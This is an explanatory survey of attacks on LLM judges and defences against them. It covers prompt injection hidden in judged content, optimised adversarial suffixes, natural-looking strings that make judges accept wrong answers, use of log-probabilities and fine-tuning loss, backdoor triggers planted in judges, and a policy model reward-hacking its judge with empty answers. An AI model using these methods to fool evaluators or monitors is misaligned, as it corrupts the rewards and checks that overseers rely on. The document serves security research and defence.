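# Security of LLM judges under API-only and open-weight access

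## LLM judges and the levels of access an attacker can have

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to score, compare or rank content, mostly text or code and often written by another language model. Developers began using LLM judges because human graders are slow and costly, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, capture little of the quality of an open-ended answer. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use judges to compare chat models. Developers also use judges in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and learns from the reward each one earns. The judge's "Yes" or "No" can be that reward. Other judges check dataset labels, follow the actions of AI agents, mark exams, moderate posts or help review papers.

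Anyone who benefits from a good verdict has a reason to tamper with it, and their success may depend on how much of the judge they can see. Outsiders can use an API-only judge only by sending requests to a company's programming interface (API) and reading the responses. An open-weight judge has parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and inspect. There are several levels of access between seeing only the verdict and having all the weights.

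### What the judge reads

In a survey of the field, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X_n, C)

An LLM judge is a model with parameters θ that takes n items to evaluate, X_n, and a context C, and returns a result R, which may be a score, a label, a ranking or a written opinion. The three judging formats differ in the number of items. In pointwise judging (n = 1), the judge might read one summary of a news article and give it 6 out of 10. In pairwise judging (n = 2), it might read two answers to "Why is the sky blue?" and name the better one. In listwise judging (n > 2), it might rank five translations of the same sentence.

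AlpacaEval uses pairwise scoring. According to *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), its judge compares each answer with a reference answer and returns a win, a tie or a loss, from which the benchmark computes a win rate. Under pointwise scoring, an attacker only has to raise the score of their own answer, but under pairwise scoring that answer has to beat another one, which the attacker usually cannot read.

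The context C is, in practice, a prompt. It holds the instructions, the rubric (the written criteria the judge is told to apply) and the question being answered, and the operator's software pastes in the content to be judged. Some judges also get a correct reference answer. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) breaks nine common prompt templates into six kinds of component: a role for the model, such as impartial judge; the instruction to score or compare; a request that the model first write its own answer; the criteria; a request for an explanation; and the format of the rating. Only the instruction appears in all nine. Two templates ask for an explanation. Five spell out criteria, so a fair number of judges work without much of a rubric.

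### Why a judge is exposed to prompt injection

The operator wrote most of that prompt and trusts it, but the judged content comes from somebody else. The model receives both as one run of text. In a prompt injection, the attacker exploits this by placing text in the judged content that the judge treats as an instruction or as part of its own prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses an LLM judge to score whether each CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model follows the instruction.

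SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the user typed as data and never as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that mechanism separates instructions from data. Developers can put tags around the judged content, or train the model to rank instructions above anything in the content that looks like one. Both make a successful injection less likely, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever be able to prevent prompt injection completely, as programmers can with SQL injection.

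The post therefore advises developers to limit what a model can do after it reads untrusted text, for instance by denying it access to privileged tools. This helps a judge less than it helps most systems, because a judge often has no tools. The attacker wants to influence the verdict, and the judge has to read the untrusted text to reach one.

Some manipulations contain no instruction. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) distinguishes its approach from prompt injection. It looks for short, ordinary-looking strings that make a judge accept a wrong solution, and that a model in training might discover by itself because they earn reward. Training can then reinforce the use of these strings without anyone intending an attack.

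### Writing the content or changing the prompt

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) distinguishes two attacker positions that earlier work often treated as one. In a content-author attack, the attacker writes the text being judged, such as an essay or a piece of code, and the text passes through the pipeline unchanged. In a system-prompt attack, the attacker has access to the template that contains the judge's instructions.

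They tested both positions with four kinds of attack on five judges and reported the attack success rate (ASR), the standard measure in this literature:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts × 100%

Maloyan and Namiot count an attempt as successful if it moves the score by at least 2 points or changes the verdict in a comparison. A rise from 3 to 5 therefore counts, even if 5 is still a failing score. By this definition, content-author attacks succeeded in 35.7% to 53.2% of attempts, depending on the kind of attack, and system-prompt attacks in 47.2% to 68.5%. Other studies define success differently, so two ASRs are comparable only if their definitions match.

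The second position is stronger, as expected. If anything, 68.5% looks low, since someone who controls a template can write a new one. The experiment seems to measure the effect of placing hostile text in a more trusted position, which is less than full control of the pipeline.

Subtler edits to the rubric may be more worrying. Al Masoud and colleagues describe work by Ding and colleagues in which small changes to a rubric's wording cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness questions by up to 27.9%, while the judge still performed well on the benchmark meant to validate it. Those edits required no access to the weights, so whether a judge is API-only or open-weight hardly matters to someone who can rewrite the rubric.

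The level of access matters far more for attackers who write the content being judged, and most of the research concerns them. The threat model of Li, Xu and colleagues is typical. Their attacker can put anything into the submission, but cannot alter the judge's prompt or parameters, tamper with data in transit, or read competing answers. Encryption and digital signatures don't protect the operator from this attacker, because the hostile text comes from the authorised author and arrives intact.

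### From no contact to full weights

Researchers commonly sort attacks by access into two categories. White-box attacks use the judge's weights or internal values, while black-box attacks use at most its outputs. The black-box category covers a wide range of access, and some researchers divide it further. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reserves "black-box" for attackers who see only text and calls those who also see probabilities "grey-box". It is more useful to describe access one level at a time, starting with the least.

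**No contact.** At the lowest level of access, the attacker submits once, without testing the attack on the judge, and the result counts. The attacker can paste in a fixed text that has worked elsewhere, or prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses in place of the real judge, and hope that it transfers. Neither method requires test queries to the judge, so the operator has no earlier attempts to detect, but the attacker can't find out whether the attack works until it is too late to change it.

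**Verdict only.** A "Yes" or "No" carries at most one bit. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies safety judges whose deployments sort each message into one of four actions (pass, review, block, or refer to a support service), which carries at most two bits. The attacker can now work by trial and error, using one query per trial. *JudgeStealer* (2026), which concerns attackers who train a copy of a judge from its answers, gives fees and rate limits as the reasons to keep queries few, and lists stealth as a separate aim. Many near-identical submissions are easy to notice. David C expects that most attackers will have to refine their attacks, which gives an operator who keeps logs some chance of catching them early.

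**Numerical score.** A score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits, but its main value to an attacker is direction: a rise from 4 to 5 shows that the last edit helped, even if the answer still fails. The signal is noisy because a judge may score the same input differently the second time. In comparing safety judges, Li and colleagues therefore measured each attack's effect against how often the judge changed its answer when given the same attack-free input twice. An attacker also needs repeat queries to separate an edit's effect from this noise.

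If the judge gives a **written explanation**, the attacker may learn which criterion lowered the score, and perhaps the wording of the rubric. Another LLM can then use the explanation to revise the submission. However, the explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what actually determined the verdict. It also costs more, because providers such as OpenAI charge per generated token.

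**Token probabilities.** Before a language model writes a token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and then converts these numbers into probabilities. Take a judge that must answer "Yes" (the solution is correct) or "No". In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues define the logit gap as

F = z_No − z_Yes

where z_No and z_Yes are the two logits. While F is positive, "No" is the likelier answer; once F drops below zero, "Yes" is. If only these two answers are possible, the usual conversion gives

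P(Yes) = e^(z_Yes) ÷ (e^(z_Yes) + e^(z_No)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^F)

Suppose a wrong solution starts with F = 1.5. Then P(Yes) is about 18%, and the judge rejects it. The attacker changes a phrase and F falls to 0.1, which raises P(Yes) to about 48%. The edit has covered 1.4 of the 1.5 units that separated the solution from acceptance. An attacker who sees probabilities can tell that the edit helped, so they keep it and look for another small change. An attacker who sees only the verdict gets "No" both times and may well discard the edit.

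This assumes that the judge always gives the likelier answer. Some judges sample their answer according to the probabilities, and then even a verdict-only attacker can estimate P(Yes) by asking repeatedly. Telling 18% from 48% with a margin of two standard errors takes about 20 queries for each version. Most single edits change P(Yes) by much less, and telling 18% from 20% takes about 3,000 queries for each version.

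An API that reports the log-probabilities of both Yes and No reveals F, because ln P(No) − ln P(Yes) equals z_No − z_Yes. A customer of this simple kind of judge can therefore get the same quantity that the owner of the weights would compute. This method requires knowing which token holds the verdict. When Li and colleagues checked their yes/no judges on 2,200 prompts, the verdict was always the first generated token. A judge that reasons at length before it answers is harder to read, because the gap at the final word depends on the reasoning the model has just written.

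An outsider's access to log probabilities varies by provider and model. OpenAI's API reference offers them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. In mid-2025, Microsoft's documentation listed them as unsupported for the reasoning models it hosts. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that requests for log probabilities were rejected on the first GPT-5 models and worked inconsistently on GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, even with reasoning switched off. Intermediaries can also remove them. Li and colleagues reached five LLM judges through a relay service that did not pass log probabilities on, so they asked each judge to write a probability into its answer, which is weaker evidence. Three of the five judges were open-weight models. Open weights let an attacker compute log probabilities directly, but a given experiment may not use that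 option.

**A fine-tuning interface.** Some providers let customers train a private version of a closed model on their own examples, and report the training loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the desired output. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues used this loss to find which candidate attack text came nearest to working. They submitted the candidates as training examples, each paired with the output they wanted, and compared the reported losses. They set the learning rate so close to zero that the training barely changed the model. For the yes/no judge above, with "Yes" as the desired output, the loss would be ln(1 + e^F), and the edit that moved F from 1.5 to 0.1 would lower it from about 1.70 to 0.74.

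The real signal was noisier, and Google's interface shuffled the examples, so the researchers first had to work out which loss belonged to which text. They also targeted Gemini models acting as assistants rather than judges, with injections hidden in web pages, code and other documents. Each attack took 90 fine-tuning calls, or roughly 15 hours against Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours against Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the whole set of attacks cost under $10. The ASR was 82% on 1.0 Pro and 65% on 1.5 Flash. A control run that replaced the losses with random numbers still reached 61% and 44%, so the loss information added about 21 percentage points in each case.

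This level of access is becoming less common. In April 2025 Google capped the learning rate and required batches of at least four examples, so customers can no longer match a loss to a single text. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing users after 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason there for the decision, which may be unrelated to attacks.

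**Full weights.** An attacker who has downloaded the judge can compute F for any text as often as their hardware allows, without paying fees or appearing in anyone's logs. The weights also provide gradients, which estimate how F would respond to a change at each position in the text, so the attacker can pick promising edits instead of guessing. Even without gradients, the weights reveal more than an API does. The search in *AdvJudge-Zero* starts with the 300 most likely tokens at the first position, while OpenAI's API returns at most 20. The attacker needs computing hardware and the skill to use it.

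Another advantage of open weights for an attacker is that a downloaded judge stays the same until its operator replaces it. An attack tuned to an API model loses its target when the provider retires that model. In October 2026, OpenAI shut down the GPT-4 models that many judge studies had used, and the original GPT-5 is due to follow on 11 December.

### Knowledge of the prompt

An attacker at any of these levels may or may not know the judge's prompt and rubric. Jev, one of the systems that Li, Huang and colleagues tested, is a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that answers preset questions with probabilities. Outsiders cannot inspect its weights, but TypeSafe AI publishes a recommended list of safety questions, so if a developer copies the list, any attacker can read the exact wording. The researchers therefore grade attackers by what they know. At the first grade, the attacker sees only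 the decision. At the second, which the researchers regard as the realistic default, the attacker also knows the questions. At the third, the attacker buys access to Jev, at $0.042 per million input tokens, and rehearses in private.

An outsider can gain several levels of access at once by recreating the judge. A student whose essay goes to an API-only judge sees at most a mark, because the detailed response goes to the school. But the student can become a customer of the same provider. If they use the same model and prompt as the judge, they can recreate it and read whatever scores, explanations and probabilities the API returns.

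The reverse case is an open-weight judge with a secret prompt. Here the attacker can compute F to many decimal places, but only for a guessed prompt. The guess matters, since Li and colleagues found that a judge's resistance to attack varied considerably from one template to another. Their classification obscures this a little because it puts attackers who know the evaluation prompt and scoring rules in the same class as those who carry out white-box optimisation, though an attacker can have the weights without knowing the prompt. For example, a company can download a public model, write a private rubric for it and show neither to the people it grades.

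## Experiments that use the weights of open judges

White-box experiments usually put the attacker in a strong position because the researchers run the judge themselves and know the prompt it receives when they search for text that changes its verdict.

### Turning an attack into an optimisation problem

To search efficiently, an attacker needs a number that falls as the judge gets closer to the desired verdict. For a yes/no judge, this can be the same loss as in the fine-tuning attack, ln(1 + e^F), where F is the logit gap. The attacker then looks for a short string of tokens, δ, that minimizes the loss when included in the submission.

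Text makes this awkward because it changes in jumps. There is no word halfway between "good" and "correct". Inside the model, though, each token starts as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and the arithmetic would work just as well on fractions. The loss therefore has a gradient, g, with one entry for each token that could stand at a given position. Replacing token a with token b moves one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so

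change in loss ≈ g_b − g_a

If the string has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Someone limited to queries would have to try them one by one, but someone with the weights can estimate the effect of all of them in a single calculation.

The estimate is rough because gradients are accurate only for small steps, and a swap is a large one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the usual method, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It tries a random sample of them on the model, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 to jailbreak chat models, or get them to answer requests they would normally refuse.

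### Optimised text against pairwise judges

*Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan et al., 2024) adapts this kind of search to judges that pick the best of several answers. In its method, JudgeDeceiver, the attacker knows the question, their own answer and the judge's prompt, which benchmarks often publish. The attacker does not know the competing answers, or where their own answer will appear in the prompt. The attacker therefore uses GPT-3.5 to write plausible competing answers, and searches for one suffix that makes the attacker's answer beat them from every position.

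The loss has three terms, with weights α, β and λ:

L = α·L_aligned + β·L_enhancement + λ·L_perplexity

L_aligned, the target-aligned generation loss, is the negative log-probability that the judge writes a particular sentence, such as "Output (B) is the better one". Most of the words in that sentence would be the same whichever answer won, so the search could waste effort on making those words more likely. L_enhancement, the target-enhancement loss, is the negative log-probability of the option letter alone, here "B". This term gives the letter extra weight, since L_aligned already includes it. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the term as emphasising positional features because the letter stands for the answer's place in the prompt.

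L_perplexity, the adversarial perplexity loss, makes the suffix look more natural. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Some filters reject text with high perplexity, so an attacker has a reason to keep it low.

Shi and colleagues tested JudgeDeceiver on two open-weight judges, Mistral-7B and OpenChat-3.5. They hand-picked 20 questions, half from MT-Bench and half from LLMBar, a benchmark of how well judges recognise answers that follow instructions. For each question, the judge compared one attacked answer with each of 50 answers from ten other models. An attempt succeeded if the judge chose the attacked answer, and the ASR was averaged over both orders of presentation. It was 88% to 93%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Plain GCG reached roughly 30% on OpenChat and 40% on Mistral,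 and a handwritten sentence reached roughly 10% on OpenChat and 20% on Mistral.

The handwritten sentence was a weak baseline because it only praised the answer it followed, while many handwritten injections give the judge a direct command. With Mistral-7B on the LLMBar questions, it had an ASR of 18.8%, but the attacked answer won in both orders only 0.2% of the time, so nearly all of its successes depended on the answer's position. With JudgeDeceiver, the attacked answer won in both orders 79% to 87% of the time.

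The researchers also removed the loss terms one at a time, using a single question and Mistral-7B. Without any suffix, the judge chose the attacker's answer 1% of the time. With all three terms it did so 97% of the time, without L_aligned 87%, and without L_enhancement 84%. The attack evidently needs only one of these two terms to achieve most of its effect. Removing L_perplexity raised the ASR to 98%, so using this term to make the text more natural lowered the ASR by only one percentage point. Even with it, the suffixes still read like disjointed scraps of English.

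JudgeDeceiver has practical limits that these figures don't show. Each suffix is optimised for one question and takes up to 600 rounds of search to find. That is manageable for someone entering a single essay in a competition, but someone trying to climb a leaderboard with hundreds of questions would have to repeat the search for each one. The attack also becomes less reliable when the judge compares more answers than the attacker prepared for. A suffix optimised in sets of four answers won 98% to 100% of the time when the judge compared two, three or four, but 79% when it compared five. In a later version of the paper, Shi and colleagues extended the attack to search results and to AI agents' choice of tools. They also found that three existing detection methods, two of them based on perplexity, gave insufficient protection.

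Gradient search did far less well in a 2025 experiment on smaller judges. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, used GCG against Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B, with pairs of answers that people had already compared. Their attacker adds a suffix to answer B and pursues one of two goals. The verdict attack maximises

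P(B) − P(A)

and ignores whatever else the judge writes. The justification attack also tries to change the judge's explanation. It raises the probability of favourable words such as "accurate", lowers that of unfavourable ones such as "irrelevant", and adds P(B) to the total.

Here an attempt succeeded if the judge changed its verdict to the attacked answer. The verdict attack had an ASR of 31.2% on Qwen and 32.4% on Falcon, and the justification attack had an ASR of 15.2% and 16.7%. Handwritten suffixes, which this time included direct appeals to choose answer B, succeeded about 5% of the time. Random text of the same length changed 1.2% to 1.5% of verdicts, and successful suffixes with their tokens shuffled changed about 3%. These two controls show that adding just any text is not enough to match the attacks, and that the order of the tokens matters.

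The lower figure for the justification attack is unsurprising, since its search has to serve several aims at once. But the ASR counts only changed verdicts, not how often the suffix made the explanation more favourable. A more favourable explanation could matter more than the verdict to an attacker who expects a person to read the explanation.

The rest of the comparison calls for caution. Maloyan and colleagues did not swap the order of the answers, so a suffix that only strengthened a judge's bias towards the second position would count as a success. They also report an attack success rate of only 23% to 24% for JudgeDeceiver, which they describe as a set of universal templates that needs no access to the judge's parameters. Shi and colleagues' original JudgeDeceiver computes gradients from the weights and produces a new suffix for every question, so the rerun may have tested a weaker attack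 than the original.

### Searching among ordinary strings

Gradient search poorly represents the threat of a language model that learns during training to fool the judge that rewards it. Such a model samples from its own probabilities, so it would almost never produce the strings that GCG finds. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li et al., accepted at NeurIPS 2026) measured the perplexity of GCG strings at between a million and a hundred million. It sought strings with a perplexity between 1 and 100, which a model might write by itself.

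Their method is a beam search, which builds text one token at a time and keeps only the most probable versions at each step. It needs no gradients or starting list of known attacks. The judge model receives a question and a cue that a solution follows. The search takes the 300 most probable next tokens, extends them, and keeps the 200 most probable two-token strings. It continues up to seven tokens, where it keeps five strings. This yields 690 candidates for each of 50 questions. The researchers then put each candidate into the full judge prompt as the answer to be judged, and keep those that change the verdict from "No" to "Yes". For one judge and one dataset, the process takes 30 to 40 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2020.

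Li and colleagues ran it on six general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each judge had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer, on three sets of mathematics problems (AIME, MATH and GSM8K) and one set covering many subjects (MultiRLVR). They measured the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. When a string replaced the whole answer, the FPR passed 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset, and was 69% and 79% in the other two. Ten hand-picked strings from earlier work on a judge called Master-RM did about as well as the new strings on GSM8K, but their average FPR was 54% to 72% on the other three datasets.

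These are ensemble rates, meaning that a problem counts as a false positive if *any* string in the collection fools the judge on it. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the collection had 936 strings and an FPR of 99.85%. The best single string had an FPR of 32.7%, the best ten together 61.5%, and the best 70 together 71.0%. An attacker with the weights can try all 936 in private and submit one that works, provided they also know the reference answer in the judge's prompt. An attacker who gets only one attempt has a success rate much closer to 32.7%, which is still high for a string of at most seven tokens that contains no mathematics.

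### Replacing an answer or adding to it

The FPR is much lower when the string is added to a wrong answer than when it replaces the answer. To test this, Li and colleagues put the correct answer to a different problem into a stock phrase such as "Therefore, ..." and added one of the strings to the end. Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these wrong answers. The table gives average ensemble FPRs over the four datasets.

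| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 6% | 0% |
| Master-RM | 6% | 0% |

Omni-Judge, Qwen2.5-RLVR and Master-RM are specialised judges, trained to check answers. The strings used against them came from searches on the general-purpose models. When the researchers searched Omni-Judge directly, they found 526 strings that it accepted, but 491 contained a correct answer, and each of the other 35 worked on only one problem.

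The two columns show results from different tests. Replacing the answer with a string tests whether a judge will approve an answer with no content. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a model can write anything and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. It is also the cleaner experiment, because only the string can explain the "Yes". Adding a string to a wrong answer tests whether the string can outweigh visible evidence that the answer is wrong. This is usually the relevant test for a person who submits work to a judge, since a submission of a few stray tokens would look absurd to anyone who opened it.

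Part of the drop comes from the design of the experiment. For the general-purpose judges, Li and colleagues added only the 200 most effective strings from each dataset to the wrong answers, but used the full collections when replacing the answers. The wrong answers were also very short, and the strings might be more or less effective after a page of confident but mistaken working. Even so, a smaller collection can hardly explain a fall from 100% to 8%, and Qwen3-4B's judgment evidently does depend on the answer when there is one.

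Neither column estimates how often a model in training would write such a string.

The researchers also looked into why the strings work. They discarded every string that contained a special marker, the name of a chat role, a label such as "answer", or a word like "yes", and repeated the replacement test with strings from other model families. Omni-Judge's FPR fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Omni-Judge had mostly been reacting to imitations of the markup that separates speakers in a chat, which an operator can strip from submissions. Qwen3-30B's FPR fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single everyday word of agreement followed by a comma made it accept 50% to 87% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Operators can't ban ordinary words from submissions, so Qwen3-30B needs a different remedy.

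With the weights, Li and colleagues could also examine the model's internal values just before the verdict. In three judges, the successful strings shifted these values partly in a common direction. That direction pointed slightly away from "No", with a cosine of −0.08 to −0.18 (−1 would mean exactly opposite), which is weak but well beyond chance. The researchers present this as a description of strings that had already worked and do not claim that it explains why they worked.

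### Retraining a judge on the strings that fool it

The same strings can be used as training data for a defence. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three of the judges on 10,000 examples each, half with "Yes" as the right verdict and half with "No". The "No" examples included bare strings, realistic wrong answers, and strings inside plausible solutions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

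This hardening cut Omni-Judge's FPR against the strings in the training set from 99.1% to zero and Qwen3-30B's from 99.4% to 3.7%, while both still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers. Against strings found on other model families, Qwen3-30B's FPR fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, but Omni-Judge's did not improve, at 30.4% before hardening and 32.3% after.

The researchers trace this failure to the mix of strings in Omni-Judge's training set. Of the 265 strings, 44% imitated chat markup and most of the others were short plain strings, so the judge was trained on very few of any other kind. When the researchers sorted the strings into nine kinds by form and gave each kind equal exposure, the FPR on unfamiliar strings fell to 10.0%.

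Other mixtures made Omni-Judge more vulnerable to unfamiliar strings. Its FPR on those strings was 4.0% after training on ten strings spread across the kinds, but 98.2% after training on the ten most effective strings, more than three times the original judge's rate. Training on 50 strings, also chosen by kind but mostly from two kinds, raised it to 99.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may have played a part. But the two judges with the high rates rejected nearly all the strings they had trained on, so an operator who tested only those strings would have believed that the hardening had succeeded.

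An attacker who knows about the defence can search again. When Li and colleagues repeated the beam search on the hardened judges, none of the 50 candidates for Omni-Judge or the 807 for Qwen3-30B worked. They also ran searches on two other models and found 3,954 new strings. On these, the better version of Omni-Judge had an FPR of 12.3%. Qwen3-30B had an FPR of 10.3%, compared with 0.4% in the earlier test. Both searches look for natural strings. A gradient search is a more demanding adaptive attack, and anyone who obtained the hardened weights could run one.

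### What a model in training discovers

In the experiments so far, researchers searched for weaknesses themselves, but Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to test whether a model would find them unaided. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 500 problems from MATH, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they called a run collapsed if the judge approved 200 or more wrong ones.

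Five of 10 runs collapsed with the original judge and none of 10 with the hardened judge. The average number of wrong answers approved per run fell from 655 to 42. The model also learned slightly more mathematics, with 19.0% of its answers correct, up from 15.4%. On GSM8K, 3 of 10 runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the hardened one.

The model's trick, giving empty answers, was cruder than most of what the search had found. Across the 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of the wrong answers that the judge approved were empty. In one run, the model wrote coherent mathematics for the first 150 steps, then gave shorter and shorter answers until they were empty by step 170. It also produced some imitations of chat markup, similar to those from the search. With the hardened judge, approved empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74, even though the search had never produced an empty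 string, only strings of one to seven tokens. A one-line rule that rejects blank answers would also have removed most of the problem, at least until the model found another trick.

Li and colleagues conclude that a high FPR in the string tests predicts trouble in training for the combination they tested, but two of their other experiments point the other way. A specialised judge called General-Verifier had an FPR below 4% on all four datasets, the best result of any judge. When it supplied the reward, all five runs collapsed, and about half of all answers were errors that it approved. If an answer broke off before reaching a result, General-Verifier made up a result in its own explanation and then approved it. Omni-Judge had an FPR above 96% on the three mathematics datasets, but the run that used it without hardening didn't collapse, because the small model never happened to write the strings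 that fool Omni-Judge.

The size of the model being trained also matters. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced the tiny model, the original judge approved 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs, all below the threshold for collapse. A more capable model can get more of its reward from correct answers. The judge still approved many wrong answers, however, and three runs are too few to show how the problem changes with size.

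### Triggers planted in a judge

An attacker who can influence a judge's training, and not just read its weights, can plant a backdoor. The judge then behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, in which case it gives the verdict the attacker chose. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BadJudge* with a pointwise judge that scores answers from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to be the judge and added the trigger to 10% of its training examples. They also trained a second model, which served as the attacker's entry in the competition, to put the trigger in everything it writes.

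How well this works depends on what the attacker controls. The weakest attacker can only publish text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for training. This attacker cannot set the scores attached to the text, but can write good answers that contain the trigger and are likely to score well. Using a rare word as the trigger raised the average score of the attacker's model from 1.3 to 2.3, but using a distinctive style or sentence structure did not raise it. A dishonest annotator, who can also set the scores, raised the average from 1.4 to 3.0 with the rare word and from 2.4 to 4.6 with the style.

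The strongest attacker chooses which examples to alter, or publishes a finished judge for others to download. In this case, the rare-word trigger raised the average score from 1.5 to 4.9, and 94% of the answers got full marks. With the trigger in only 1% of the training data, the average still reached 4.6.

An operator would have trouble noticing the backdoor. On answers without the trigger, the judge with the rare-word backdoor gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini 45% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the original judge. Some of the style and structure triggers lowered this agreement by up to 19 percentage points, so an operator with a trusted earlier version for comparison might catch those. The attack also worked on pairwise judges. One chose the attacker's model 22.5% of the time before poisoning and 95% of the time afterward.

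Backdoors change the usual comparison between open-weight and API-only judges. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight judge to respond to a trigger and upload it under an appealing name, and the people who download it can do little to check how it was made. The attacker then needs no queries or search, because the first submission containing the trigger works. Attackers can't do this to an API-only judge unless they get inside the company that trains it. But companies also train on web text, which could contain material planted by an attacker, and their customers can't inspect or change the weights.

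An operator who has the weights of a backdoored judge can try to repair them. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of their pointwise judge with those of a pairwise judge built from the same base model. Although both judges had backdoors, the share of answers given full marks fell from 94% to zero, and the average score fell to 1.6. Fine-tuning the judge further on clean data instead reduced the share to 6%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt reduced it only to 75%. The averaging result is encouraging, but the attacker had not prepared for this defense.

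### What white-box results imply for other attackers

One working string proves that a judge has a weakness, and access to the weights helps researchers trace that weakness to a specific cause, such as chat markup or a single ordinary word. The success rates are harder to generalize to other attackers because they depend on advantages the researchers gave themselves, including knowing the judge's exact prompt, testing a judge that doesn't change, and making unlimited attempts that nobody else sees.

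*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tests an open-weight classifier that labels harmful text, using attacks that need its weights and attacks that don't. Harmless wording placed around the text changed at most 6.7% of the classifier's verdicts, while a gradient search on its weights changed 21 of 30 (70%). The 70% rate is relevant to anyone who relies on that classifier, since its weights are public, but it would be a poor estimate for a similar classifier behind an API, unless text prepared on an open model also worked there.

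## Attacks prepared on one model and sent to another

An attacker who cannot inspect a judge can prepare the attack on another model, a surrogate. They give the surrogate the task the judge probably performs, search for text that raises its scores, and submit the result to the real judge once. The method relies on both models sharing a weakness. This is plausible because developers train their models on similar text in similar ways.

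### Universal phrases learned on a small model

In an early test on LLM judges, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*) prepared attacks on a surrogate, FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They then sent the attacks to Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, all now long out of date. The judges scored summaries of news articles and replies in conversations from 1 to 5.

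The researchers wanted a universal phrase, one that raises the score of any text it follows. Their search tries each word in an English word list at the end of 40 sample summaries (or 24 replies) and keeps the word that raises the average score most. It then looks for a second word to follow the first, and so on up to four. It needs no gradients, but it does use the surrogate's probabilities to compute a fractional score:

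score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

A fractional score shows small improvements that a whole-number score would not. The researchers also ran GCG starting from the finished phrases, but it did not improve them and sometimes made them worse.

Most of the words the search chose for scoring judges were rare terms of praise. The resulting phrases worked almost perfectly on the surrogate. Attaching the four-word phrase to a summary improved its average rank among the 16 summaries of each article from 8.5 to 1.03. The table shows the average overall-quality scores with the same phrases on other models.

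| Judge | Summaries, no phrase | Summaries, four words | Replies, no phrase | Replies, four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (surrogate) | 3.73 | 4.74 | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Llama2-7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.32 | 3.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

These averages support a much weaker claim than the paper's abstract, which reports that transferred phrases can produce maximum scores whatever the text. The phrases raised Llama2-7B's scores, barely changed Mistral-7B's, and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. Shorter phrases worked better on GPT-3.5. Three words raised its average score for replies from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding a fourth lowered it to less than 2.57. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases begin to overfit the surrogate. An attacker with one attempt would not know to stop at three words, because the fourth still raised scores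 on FlanT5-xl.

Transfer was far stronger when the judges rated only how well a reply continued the conversation. A one-word attack raised Mistral-7B's average score from 2.01 to 3.30 and GPT-3.5's from 3.02 to 4.85. The paper prints identical figures for GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-xl in this test, so one set must be a mistake. They are probably GPT-3.5's, because they all fit whole-number scores averaged over the 48 test conversations, and only GPT-3.5 gave whole-number scores.

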